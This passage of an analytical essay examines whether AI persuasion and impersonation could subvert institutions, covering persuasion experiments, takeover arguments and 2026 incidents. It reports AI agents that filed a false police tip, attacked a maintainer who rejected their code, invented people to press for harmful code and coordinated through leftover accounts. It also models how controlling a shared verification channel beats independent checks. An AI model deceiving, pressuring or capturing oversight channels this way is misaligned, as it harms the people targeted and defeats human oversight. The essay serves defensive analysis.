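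Limiting access reduces the harm that undetected impostors can do. A new web developer does not need a defence contractor's export-controlled files. A software project can require a second maintainer to approve each release. The registry should enforce this rule, because an attacker who controls a maintainer's computer can switch off any safeguard that runs there. The rule would probably have stopped the axios release. It would have been harder to apply to XZ Utils, because the second maintainer, Jia Tan, was the impostor.

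Code review depends on reviewers seeing what users will install. Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in files that looked like test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged release, so someone who read the public code would have missed those instructions. A project can have an independent computer build the package from the public code and compare the result with the release. In the axios case, the malicious code was in a separate package that the attackers had first published about 18 hours earlier. A reviewer could reasonably have asked why such a popular library suddenly needed that package.

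Users can also wait before installing an update, as Datadog Security Labs recommends. A one-day delay would have protected them from the bad axios versions, but a one-week delay would have been too short for XZ Utils. Delay works only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime. It also leaves users exposed for longer when an update fixes a security flaw, so urgent fixes need a faster route with a separate review.

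## AI against expert human persuaders

An infiltrator who has won a job or a maintainer's trust still has to persuade people, as does a fraudster on the phone. If AI is more persuasive than skilled humans, cases in which humans did most of the talking may understate what impersonators could soon achieve. Case records can't show whether it is, because nobody ran the same fraud once with a human and once with an AI. Researchers have compared the two in experiments, mostly through typed conversations about politics, charity and quiz questions. In most of these experiments the AI did not pose as a particular person, so the results show how persuasive an impersonator might be once a target is listening.

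### Debaters and canvassers

A fair comparison needs a good human opponent working in the same format as the AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbot conversations with a human advocate's 30-to-60-second video, so any difference could come from the format. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger opponents and had them type in the same chat window as the AI. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants.

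In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was human. They measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

The weakest opponents were ordinary Prolific members. A stronger group had come top in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.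 Later, 43 of them returned for coaching and tried again.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI shifted opinions by about 13 points on average. The best individual human, a coached debater, shifted them by an estimated 9.9 points.

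AI therefore moved opinions about one and a half times as far as champion debaters did, which is a clear lead but not a vast one. AI's lower price may matter more to an institution than the extra five points, because a fraud ring that could never have hired a thousand world-class debaters can now run a chatbot that is slightly more persuasive.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An outsider who wanted lasting control of a board would have to keep persuading its members, but one who wanted a single vote or payment would only need the effect to last until the decision.

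### Why the AI won

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply of about 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues think this volume of information explains most of the AI's lead, and they tested the idea in two ways.

The researchers first tried to bring the humans up to the AI's level. In two four-hour sessions, the returning debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

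The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed. Its claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants who talked to the restricted AI also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but their ratings of its empathy and company fell only about half as much.

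Across the groups of humans and AI models, the total number of claims was a very good predictor of how far opinions moved, and a better one than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell which partners were making things up, so a persuader with no regard for the truth would lose little by inventing facts.

The tie is good evidence that the AI's lead depends on length or speed, but the researchers limited both at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. The number of claims alone doesn't easily explain the tie either. The coached debaters' 54% increase was only 1.6 extra claims, so they made about 4.6 per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed AI, yet they were just as persuasive. Either the debaters made up for having fewer claims in some other way, or each extra claim adds less persuasion than the correlation suggests.

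An AI posing as a person may have to give up much of this advantage. Typing 294 words in under a second would reveal that it is a machine, and a cloned voice on the telephone can't talk much faster than the real one. On this evidence, a disguised AI would argue about as well as a champion debater, which is still far better than most fraudsters. It could keep its advantage in email, because the recipient doesn't see how long a message took to write.

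### Donations and petitions

Impersonators usually need someone to act, not just change their opinion. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

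The AI's effect was more than three times as large as the canvassers'. This ratio compares increases over the control group, so the ratio of total donations was smaller if people in that group also gave. In *Import AI 462*, Clark quoted a smaller gap between the AI and the canvassers from the paper's first version, 10.8 pence instead of 14.7, but the AI clearly outperformed them in both versions. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

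In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI to ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

| Experiment | Models, pooled | Participants | Increase in signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8,000 | 12.8 percentage points |
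| March 2026 | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9,950 | 19.7 percentage points |

Both figures compare people whom an AI tried to persuade with people who chatted with an AI about something neutral, so neither shows that AI gets more signatures than a human would. The larger effect in 2026 is also poor evidence that newer models are more persuasive, because the researchers had changed some of the petitions and told the models to use techniques designed to get people to act.

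The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best approaches for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, which rose by 16.2 points. They rose by 23.7 points when the model was told it could combine all the techniques. However, with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the experiments could have missed a weak relationship between changing opinions and getting signatures.

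The AI had its largest effect on signing among people who already supported the cause, so it mostly got people to do something they approved of. That is much more like asking a willing employee to do the chief executive a routine favour than asking an employee to break a rule.

### Following wrong advice

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could talk people into mistakes that cost them money. Quiz takers earned a reward for correct answers. A partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human rewarded for success, tried to steer them toward the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and toward a wrong answer on the others.

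Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. When that answer was wrong, they still chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, since people who took the quiz alone got about 70% of the questions right. Misleading advice from Claude cut accuracy by about 15 percentage points from that level, and misleading advice from humans cut it by about 8.

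Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about one point with each question, so by the tenth it was about 4 points ahead. The decline came mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After confidently rejecting one of these answers, quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders saw no similar drop. A second model, DeepSeek v3, also became less persuasive over the quiz. It clearly beat the humans only when arguing for wrong answers, and the researchers had to compare it with humans from the earlier experiment.

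Quiz takers could notice Claude's mistakes because they knew some of the answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) chose questions on which people do about as well as chance. In one experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They came to follow the advice only 21% of the time when it was from an AI that had always been wrong, and 67% of the time when it was from one that had always been right. In another experiment, participants got no feedback and did not learn which adviser to distrust. They followed the wrong one 48% of the time and the right one 38% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

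The sceptics' prediction that people will discount unreliable AI therefore seems right where mistakes come to light quickly, as false invoices usually do in an accounts office. But a ministry may never learn whether an adviser described another government's position correctly. It can get that feedback by checking a few of the adviser's claims, chosen at random, against other sources.

People may also start out trusting an AI more than a human. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. An AI system that an official knowingly consults might therefore influence the official more than an impostor could.

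### A false friend for seven days

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds an affectionate relationship by text over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues simulated the trust-building stage. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed to be human. One was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners kept the conversation platonic.

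The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be rare if both were trusted equally). On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

A difference of six people is weak evidence, especially since the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, so the results leave out those who lost interest.

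The trust result is still useful because the amount of information in the AI's messages can't easily explain it. The AI's instructions limited its messages to between 10 and 30 words, and its software added delays and small typing errors. Volunteers praised it as a good listener and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Patience and constant attention seem to be a second source of influence, and unlike long messages, they do not reveal that the sender is a machine.

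The researchers also interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations. All 34 they asked about AI said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But the operations had not automated whole relationships, because forced labour still cost less. They left the final request for money to their most skilled people, apparently because they did not yet trust AI with it.

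### How an official's situation differs

In most of the experiments, volunteers had little to lose. A wrong answer lost them part of a small reward, and they could donate at most £1. An official who could lose their job might be more careful. But nearly all of Hofling's nurses obeyed even though a real patient was involved, so high stakes do not guarantee resistance. None of the AI experiments compared the same request at low and high stakes.

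Officials also know their subject. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the policy issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The difference is modest, and even well-informed members of the public know less than a specialist who has worked on a rule for years.

One experiment did give participants a duty to refuse. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), volunteers played the secretary of an invented company and took phone calls from an AI, without being told it was an AI. In one call, it tried to get sensitive information, such as a password. One group of 60 people received no warning, and three other groups of 60 received increasingly strong ones. In the unwarned group, 46 people gave the information away, compared with 20 in the group with the strongest warning, which included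 the news that fraudsters had already targeted the company by phone.

A clear duty cut the success rate from 77% to 33%. One in three is still a lot, though the secrets were invented, so the volunteers had less reason to protect them than a real secretary would have. But the AI was a 2023 model with noticeable pauses, and a current one would probably sound more convincing. The warnings also led some volunteers in the later groups to refuse to share even public information.

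Of the 116 volunteers who didn't give away the information, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to pass the call to a colleague or asking the caller to email the company's general address. They had no colleagues in the experiment and invented this step as part of playing a secretary.

None of the experiments compared targets who could consult a colleague with targets who could not. This may be the most important omission, given how few nurses obeyed in the hospital study that let them consult. A better persuader has a larger relative advantage when several people must agree. If each official would wrongly approve a proposal 30% of the time, three independent officials would all approve it 2.7% of the time. If an AI could speak to all three and raise each one's rate to 50%, they would all approve it 12.5% of the time, more than four times as often.

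In these experiments only one persuader spoke, but institutions normally hear from both sides. A minister who hears a case for dropping a trade objection will normally hear the case for keeping it from somebody else. If that person can use AI too, the contest may be roughly even. A demand for secrecy, however, would keep the other side from arguing at all.

Preparing people beforehand seems to help them resist persuasion by AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a short exercise, in which people play a language model in training, cut by 42% the odds that an AI would later persuade them. If half would otherwise have been persuaded, about 37% would be after the exercise. However, the result only just reached statistical significance, and training did little for real employees in the phishing trials.

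### Weeks of contact and personal knowledge

Most of the differences so far suggest that laboratory experiments overstate the danger to institutions. However, the experiments could miss some of the danger from long campaigns, because most of them lasted only minutes. An impostor can spend months on a real target, learn their worries and loyalties, and wait until they are having a bad day.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran the longest test. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They asked those who already used another AI to bring a summary of their preferences. Over the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on it.

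Those participants moved by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Other participants used the chatbot without any hidden persuasion, then had a single openly persuasive conversation. They moved by 0.49 points, about ten times as far. The effects on support for a payment of $1,500 a month were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The hidden campaign exposed its targets to little persuasion. Four in ten never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and the average target had between two and three in eight weeks. These conversations typically contained 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open campaign. But low exposure does not fully explain the results, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject heard more arguments and were no more persuaded. The targets also became slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to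 persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

This is good evidence that time and familiarity do little by themselves, but weaker evidence about an impostor posing as a colleague. Most people rarely discuss basic income with a chatbot, but colleagues on the same contract discuss the contract every day, so an impostor would not have to wait for a chance to bring it up. Velez and colleagues also told the chatbot to hold back to avoid suspicion. They measured opinions about a policy, whereas the partners in the romance simulation asked people for a favour after winning their trust.

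Knowing the target seems to add less to an AI's persuasiveness than one might expect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for five days. Some versions of the AI remembered earlier conversations or had a profile of the user, and one had neither. How close, competent and useful the AI seemed changed mainly with repeated contact, whichever version people used. The AI gave advice and had no hidden aim, but Akbulut and colleagues also cite earlier research in which tailoring political arguments to the listener had only a small effect on persuasion.

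Yet personal detail clearly raised click rates in the Braunschweig phishing experiment, probably because it made a false message look genuine. In a political conversation, by contrast, the listener is already paying attention and wants to know whether the argument is good. If this explanation is right, personal knowledge helps an impersonator mainly at the start, when the target is deciding whether the contact is real.

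The debaters, canvassers and AI models were all strangers to the people they talked to. Officials mostly take advice from people they know, and an impersonator of one of those people can exploit the existing relationship. None of these experiments combined a persuasive AI with the identity of someone the target already trusted, so they cannot show whether the combination would persuade more than either alone.

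An institution could compare AI with trained human persuaders by running an exercise similar to a company phishing test. Staff would agree in advance to be tested at some point during the year. Over several weeks, a persona run by AI or by a trained human would befriend each volunteer through work and then ask them to break a harmless rule. Half the volunteers would have a named colleague to consult about unusual requests. The results would show how much more often people comply with the AI than with the human, if at all, and how much having a colleague to consult reduces compliance. Researchers would have to limit volunteers' emotional attachment to the persona. Gressel and colleagues kept their own deception to seven days because they feared harming people who became attached.

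## The argument that manipulation alone could defeat institutions

To take lasting control of an institution through manipulation alone, an AI would need to do more than change one person's mind, even if it argues better than a champion debater. It would have to reach the people who matter, convince them, get them to act, coordinate enough of them before anyone exposes it, and make the result irreversible.

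The idea is older than modern chatbots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among six abilities that could help a very advanced AI gain power. Such an AI could recruit supporters, talk the people confining it into releasing it, or persuade a government to adopt a policy. Bostrom's list also includes hacking and economic productivity, so an AI with all six abilities would not depend on manipulation.

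In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales outlines why an AI might try to subvert institutions. Money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, so an AI that pursues goals may seek them whatever its final goal is. Bales assumes this to ask what would follow, but doubts that AI will seek power insatiably. People could also give an AI the motive, for instance by secretly training a model to serve a foreign government.

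If the AI had a 50% chance at each of the five steps, given success at the earlier ones, it would complete all five about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it would do so 59% of the time. A sceptic therefore needs to show only that one step is very hard. But an AI skilful enough to complete the first four against determined opponents would probably be good at the fifth too, so estimating each step separately and multiplying would be a mistake.

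The AI could start as an outsider or as an adviser that officials knowingly consult. An outsider has to impersonate people, as fraudsters and spies do. An adviser needs no false identity, and the institution gives it access. Past cases of impersonation are mostly evidence about outsiders.

### Reaching people and being believed

Outsiders can already reach powerful people. The person posing as Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, and the British prime minister replied to someone posing as Susie Wiles. An AI adviser would have far better access. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI systems with goals their users don't share, cites a January 2026 announcement by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. He said that Grok, xAI's model, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and that leading models would soon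 be on all of the department's networks, including classified ones.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay defending the takeover argument, suggests starting with the heads of AI companies. They tend to expect good things from AI, especially from models they helped create, and their products reach almost a billion people. Access is probably the easiest of the five steps.

Persuading people is harder. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought, because they check new claims against what they already know and whom they trust. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) summarises Mercier's evidence that, with a few exceptions, campaigns of propaganda, advertising and religious conversion have failed to persuade most people. A minister who hears that a neighbouring country is about to invade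 can similarly check the claim by asking why the embassy there has noticed nothing.

The people behind those campaigns mostly sent everybody the same message. An AI can hold a separate conversation with each person and answer their objections. It also doesn't need to persuade the public if persuading a few dozen officials is enough. The fake French defence minister got rich by convincing 2% of his known targets, a rate that would be a failure for a campaign aimed at the public.

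Maynard adds a reason why people's defences might work less well against AI. People look for grounds to doubt a speaker, such as hesitation, ignorance or something to gain. Fluent, patient help from a human adviser is some evidence of knowledge and goodwill, because it takes effort. An AI assistant produces such help with almost no effort, so its fluency and patience are not good evidence of either. The user may also be less wary than they would be with a salesperson, because the conversation is presented as help.

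Maynard applies this hypothesis to AI designed to be useful and leaves deliberate manipulation aside. He notes that people learned to distrust advertising during the twentieth century and might learn to distrust AI too. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to ignore an unreliable AI only when somebody told them the right answers afterwards.

The best-known demonstration that a clever AI could persuade a person determined to resist it is a series of games in which a human played the AI. Starting in 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, played an AI confined to a computer. In each game, he talked by text for at least two hours with a volunteer who could release the AI but was confident of refusing. The first two volunteers released it. He later played three more games, for stakes of thousands of dollars, and won one.

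A human persuader won three of the five games, which is striking if the volunteers really meant to refuse. But with so few games, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Yudkowsky won through argument, emotional pressure or something specific to the game. Each volunteer also decided alone, and releasing an imaginary AI harmed nobody. Like the study of nurses who predicted they would refuse Dr Smith's order, the games are better evidence that people overestimate their own resistance than of how often a real guard would give in.

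It is also uncertain how much better than people an AI could become at persuasion. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* comments that evolution may have optimised humans much more for persuading one another than for mathematics, which would leave AI less room to surpass them at persuasion. Another reader replies that an AI able to simulate its target accurately could try many arguments on the simulation and use the one that worked best. That would be a real advantage, but the AI would need a good enough model of the person and of the colleagues and events that might influence that person next.

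### From belief to action

In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA, a conversational AI, used discriminatory language. He became convinced that it was sentient, as Burtell and Woodside recount in *Artificial Influence* (2023). His supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave, and Lemoine then told the public. LaMDA had persuaded an insider without anyone intending it to, but Google did not accept his belief. An AI trying to persuade someone could have picked a more senior person and a less surprising claim, but it would still have needed that person's colleagues to go along.

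*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that an AI could get round this by finding several ambitious people, helping them all, and putting most effort into those who made progress, instead of issuing false orders. The essay cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte as proof that one person can win enough power over a country to direct its industry and army. A future dictator with AI surveillance might find subordinates even easier to control.

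A friend who debated the essay's author on the subject answers that there is something like an efficient market for power. So many people compete for it that the easy ways of getting it are already taken, and society reacts when someone finds a new one. People start to resist when they notice strange events, unlike a computer with a security flaw, which stays vulnerable until somebody repairs it.

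The author replies that revolutions do happen and that skill affects who wins them. Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opportunity. An AI could also wait for a crisis, or help to cause one. Widespread unemployment due to AI might be such a crisis. The author concedes that most people with revolutionary ambitions fail, which is why an AI would back several at once.

These precedents do not show that manipulation alone can defeat institutions. All three men persuaded many people, but they also had armed supporters. Bonaparte's soldiers cleared a legislative chamber, Lenin's party seized the capital with soldiers and armed workers, and Hitler's party had its own paramilitary force when President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor. Persuasion recruited many of those armed men, so it was part of the cause. But their rivals were recruiting too, and future rivals could use AI to do so.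 Failed would-be dictators are also remembered far less than successful ones, so nobody knows what share succeed.

Even a proxy who succeeded in seizing a country might not stay obedient. Someone that ruthless could stop listening to the AI once in office, or replace it with another model. To keep control, the AI would have to remain more useful to the new ruler than any alternative and hide its purpose from someone unusually experienced in betrayal.

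### Staying hidden and making it last

Backing more people raises both the chance of success and the chance of exposure. Suppose an AI supports 100 ambitious people, each with a 1% chance of winning national power and a 5% chance of revealing the scheme. There is a 63% chance that at least one wins, but less than a 1% chance that nobody reveals the scheme. If the help looked like an assistant's ordinary work, the risk of exposure might be only 0.1% per person, and the chance that nobody reveals the scheme would rise to about 90%. An AI adviser could therefore keep such a scheme secret much more easily than an impostor who has to explain who they are.

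An AI could also be good at getting strangers to cooperate. One reader's comment on the essay imagines five fairly capable people with different skills who all trust the same AI and together accomplish things none of them could do alone. They might never need to trust one another. But if one became suspicious and contacted the other four directly, they could compare what the AI had told them.

Outside the group, rivals have the strongest motive to investigate. A minister forced out by a false accusation will demand the evidence, and so will the minister's party. Journalists have their own sources, and a court normally hears the accused's side. Army officers can refuse an order they think is unlawful, and someone with access to the building can disconnect a computer. An AI that relies on words has to persuade enough of these people to isolate the rest.

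*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* replies that exposure may not change anyone's mind. If officials let an AI choose and summarise what they read, they may never see a correction, or may see it as one weak argument against many. The essay gives the example of tobacco executives, who maintained for many years that smoking was safe. The public eventually accepted the truth, but only after a delay that cost many lives, so the example is better evidence that correction can be slow than that deception can be permanent.

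To keep control, the AI would have to keep persuading people, because its effect on opinions would probably fade, officials would retire and voters would replace governments.

Bales distinguishes three ways humans could lose power to AI. AI systems could illegitimately make people do things (domination), leave them unable to build decent lives (incapacitation), or take away humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation (disenfranchisement). Bales concludes that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. An AI that deceives a cabinet might dominate it for a while, but depriving millions of people of food and shelter would require control of physical systems, or continued help from the people who run them.

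In a discussion beneath *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader asks what a very persuasive AI could do with power if it still needed humans to run civilisation. Another answers that it would convince everyone it was safe, hasten the arrival of robots that could do the work, and then take over. In that scenario, persuasion makes the takeover possible, but the robots make it irreversible because the AI no longer needs humans.

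A brief deception can do permanent harm. A false report could start a war between two countries that kills thousands of people before anyone exposes the report, even if its author never gains control of either government.

### A false order that needs five offices

Suppose an AI forges an order from a prime minister to shut down mobile phone networks in one region. The order has to get past the prime minister's private office, the interior ministry, the government's lawyers, the telecoms regulator and the company that runs the networks. If each checks it independently and accepts a false order 10% of the time, the AI succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If the AI were persuasive enough for each to accept the order half the time, it would succeed 3.1% of the time.

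Now suppose that all five offices confirm orders through the same messaging system, and the AI has a 10% chance of controlling it. If it does, each office that asks whether the order is genuine gets a convincing yes, and accepts the order 95% of the time. The AI then gets past all five 77% of the time. Its overall chance is 10% of 77%, or about 7.7%, even if the offices are otherwise as hard to fool as before.

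In the last row of the table, an interior ministry official also walks to the prime minister's office and asks in person, which exposes a false order 90% of the time.

| How the offices check | Success if each office alone is fooled 10% of the time | Success if each office alone is fooled 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent checks | 0.001% | 3.1% |
| One shared system, which the AI has a 10% chance of controlling | 7.7% | 10.6% |
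| The same system, plus one check in person | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the takeover argument depends most on the AI controlling the system that all the offices rely on. A one-in-ten chance of controlling that system helps the AI more than a fivefold increase in how easily each office is fooled. A single in-person check removes most of that advantage. People who expect manipulation to succeed usually assume, often without saying so, that the AI can control the information people use to check what they are told.

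An outsider needs technical access, as well as persuasion, to control a government's messaging system. It could get that access by breaking in, bribing an administrator, or tricking one, as Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils by being helpful. Even if it got access through deception, the attack would then depend on technical control, and the government could end it by securing the system or switching to another.

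An AI with money could hire people without having to deceive them, as North Korean workers did with the Americans who kept laptops for them. An AI with an employee's access could make a false request match the records. Combining these resources with persuasion would make an AI much more dangerous than one that could only talk, and Bostrom's argument was about an AI with several such abilities. Evidence that institutions resist persuasion gives little reassurance about such an AI.

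### The adviser that officials already trust

An institution may itself turn an AI adviser into a shared channel, in which case the AI might not need to break into one. If all five offices ask the same AI whether an order is lawful and genuine, their checks all depend on that AI.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* illustrates this with a busy politician whose AI wants to turn them against a longtime human adviser. The AI reports that the adviser is secretly disloyal. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been at work less and has left many of his tasks to his own AI. An AI-fabricated think tank report criticises his record, and constituents, some of them invented, send angry emails. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments. All six sources that seem to agree lead back to the same AI.

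Mercier's evidence is less reassuring here, because the AI is a familiar source that has usually been right. In the example, the politician once ignored its advice about an infrastructure bill, which led to $40 million in emergency repairs. The politician could now reasonably give its warnings extra weight. The AI's claim about the adviser is also quite ordinary. According to the essay, an AI probably couldn't convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, but it wouldn't need to.

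The scenario depends on openly stated pessimistic assumptions. In it, AI systems outperform people at every job done remotely, want to deceive, and may collude with one another, and nobody has taken precautions against them. The politician must also neither examine the think tank's data nor talk frankly with the accused adviser. If one independent person looks into the accusation, the AI may have to explain why the evidence doesn't exist.

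Random checks would catch an AI that lied often, but could easily miss a single important lie. If staff verify 5% of its claims against outside sources, they have a 5% chance of catching any particular lie. The chance of catching at least one lie rises to 64% if it lies 20 times and 95% if it lies 60 times. An AI adviser could therefore cause one wrong decision with much less risk of being caught than if it tried to keep control for a long time. Staff should always verify claims that would lead to a dismissal, a large payment or the use of force.

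The essay warns that officials might treat a lie they caught as an ordinary mistake. They can reduce this risk by recording mistakes and looking for a pattern. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour either side of a dispute, the chance of ten in a row favouring the same side would be about 1 in 500. An AI could also mislead without false statements, by choosing which true facts to present. To detect that, someone has to compare its summary with the original documents and look for omissions.

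Defenders can also use AI. A rival politician's model could look for flaws in the accusation, and a second model in the politician's own office could argue the adviser's case. The essay accepts that this might help but lists several ways it could fail. The models might collude, or the second might lack the information to recognise the lie. An official faced with two brilliant but contradictory arguments might trust the model they usually use. People who stop trusting AI might also fall behind rivals who keep using it.

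Courts face a similar problem when two experts disagree, and they deal with it partly by making each expert show the evidence. A government could require the same of its AI systems. As with AI agents that make payments, the second model should differ from the first and work from the original documents. The essay also advises against large memory stores shared by all of a government's AI systems, because copies of one model could use them to coordinate a false story. Separate systems would be less convenient, but they would keep the five offices' checks more independent.

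### AI systems that deceived or attacked people unasked

The takeover argument assumes that an AI might start manipulating people without being told to. A few incidents in 2026 are relevant, though none came close to taking control of an institution.

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The company had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned actions such as creating accounts and entering personal data, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote as a witness who recalled seeing someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

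The police said the tip ended up in spam and nobody investigated it. They called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported the tip "unacceptable". The company suspended live internet access for its internal tests. The model apparently treated a real form as a place to perform an example task, and nothing suggests that it was trying to influence the police. A more convincing tip could still have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

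The second incident involved matplotlib, a free graph-drawing library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to its code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then published an angry post attacking his character, as Shambaugh (2026) describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent tried to pressure him without pretending to be human.

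It is unclear whether the agent acted without being asked. Its operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering or reviewing the post. They said they had mostly sent the agent very short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined its personality included the line "Don't stand down", which either the operator or the agent could have written. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed the attack at 20%, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5%.

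The attack did not get the code accepted, but it persuaded some onlookers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent, usually where someone had linked to its post without his account. This is one person's impression, and people who already disliked his decision may have been more likely to share only the agent's version. Still, it fits the idea that manipulation works better when people hear only one side. The news site Ars Technica then published false quotations from Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had invented the quotations.

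The most deliberate deception occurred in late July, during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a software maintainer to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

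AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, but it had given them internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks and set a very hard task. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI does not know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident shows that a model can turn to impersonation to complete a task, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

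One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. This is a small example of the coordination that the takeover argument requires. AISI's security staff discovered the behaviour three days after it began, when unusual network traffic alerted them, and stopped the tests within an hour. In a separate incident in May, OpenAI agents used a wiki administrator's name for some of their edits, as Moody reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

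These incidents make it harder to argue that AI will deceive people only on a human's orders. They are much weaker evidence that such deception works, since the police ignored the tip and both software projects rejected the code. But the incidents became public because somebody noticed the deception, and a successful deception would be less likely to be noticed.

### When people stop trusting messages

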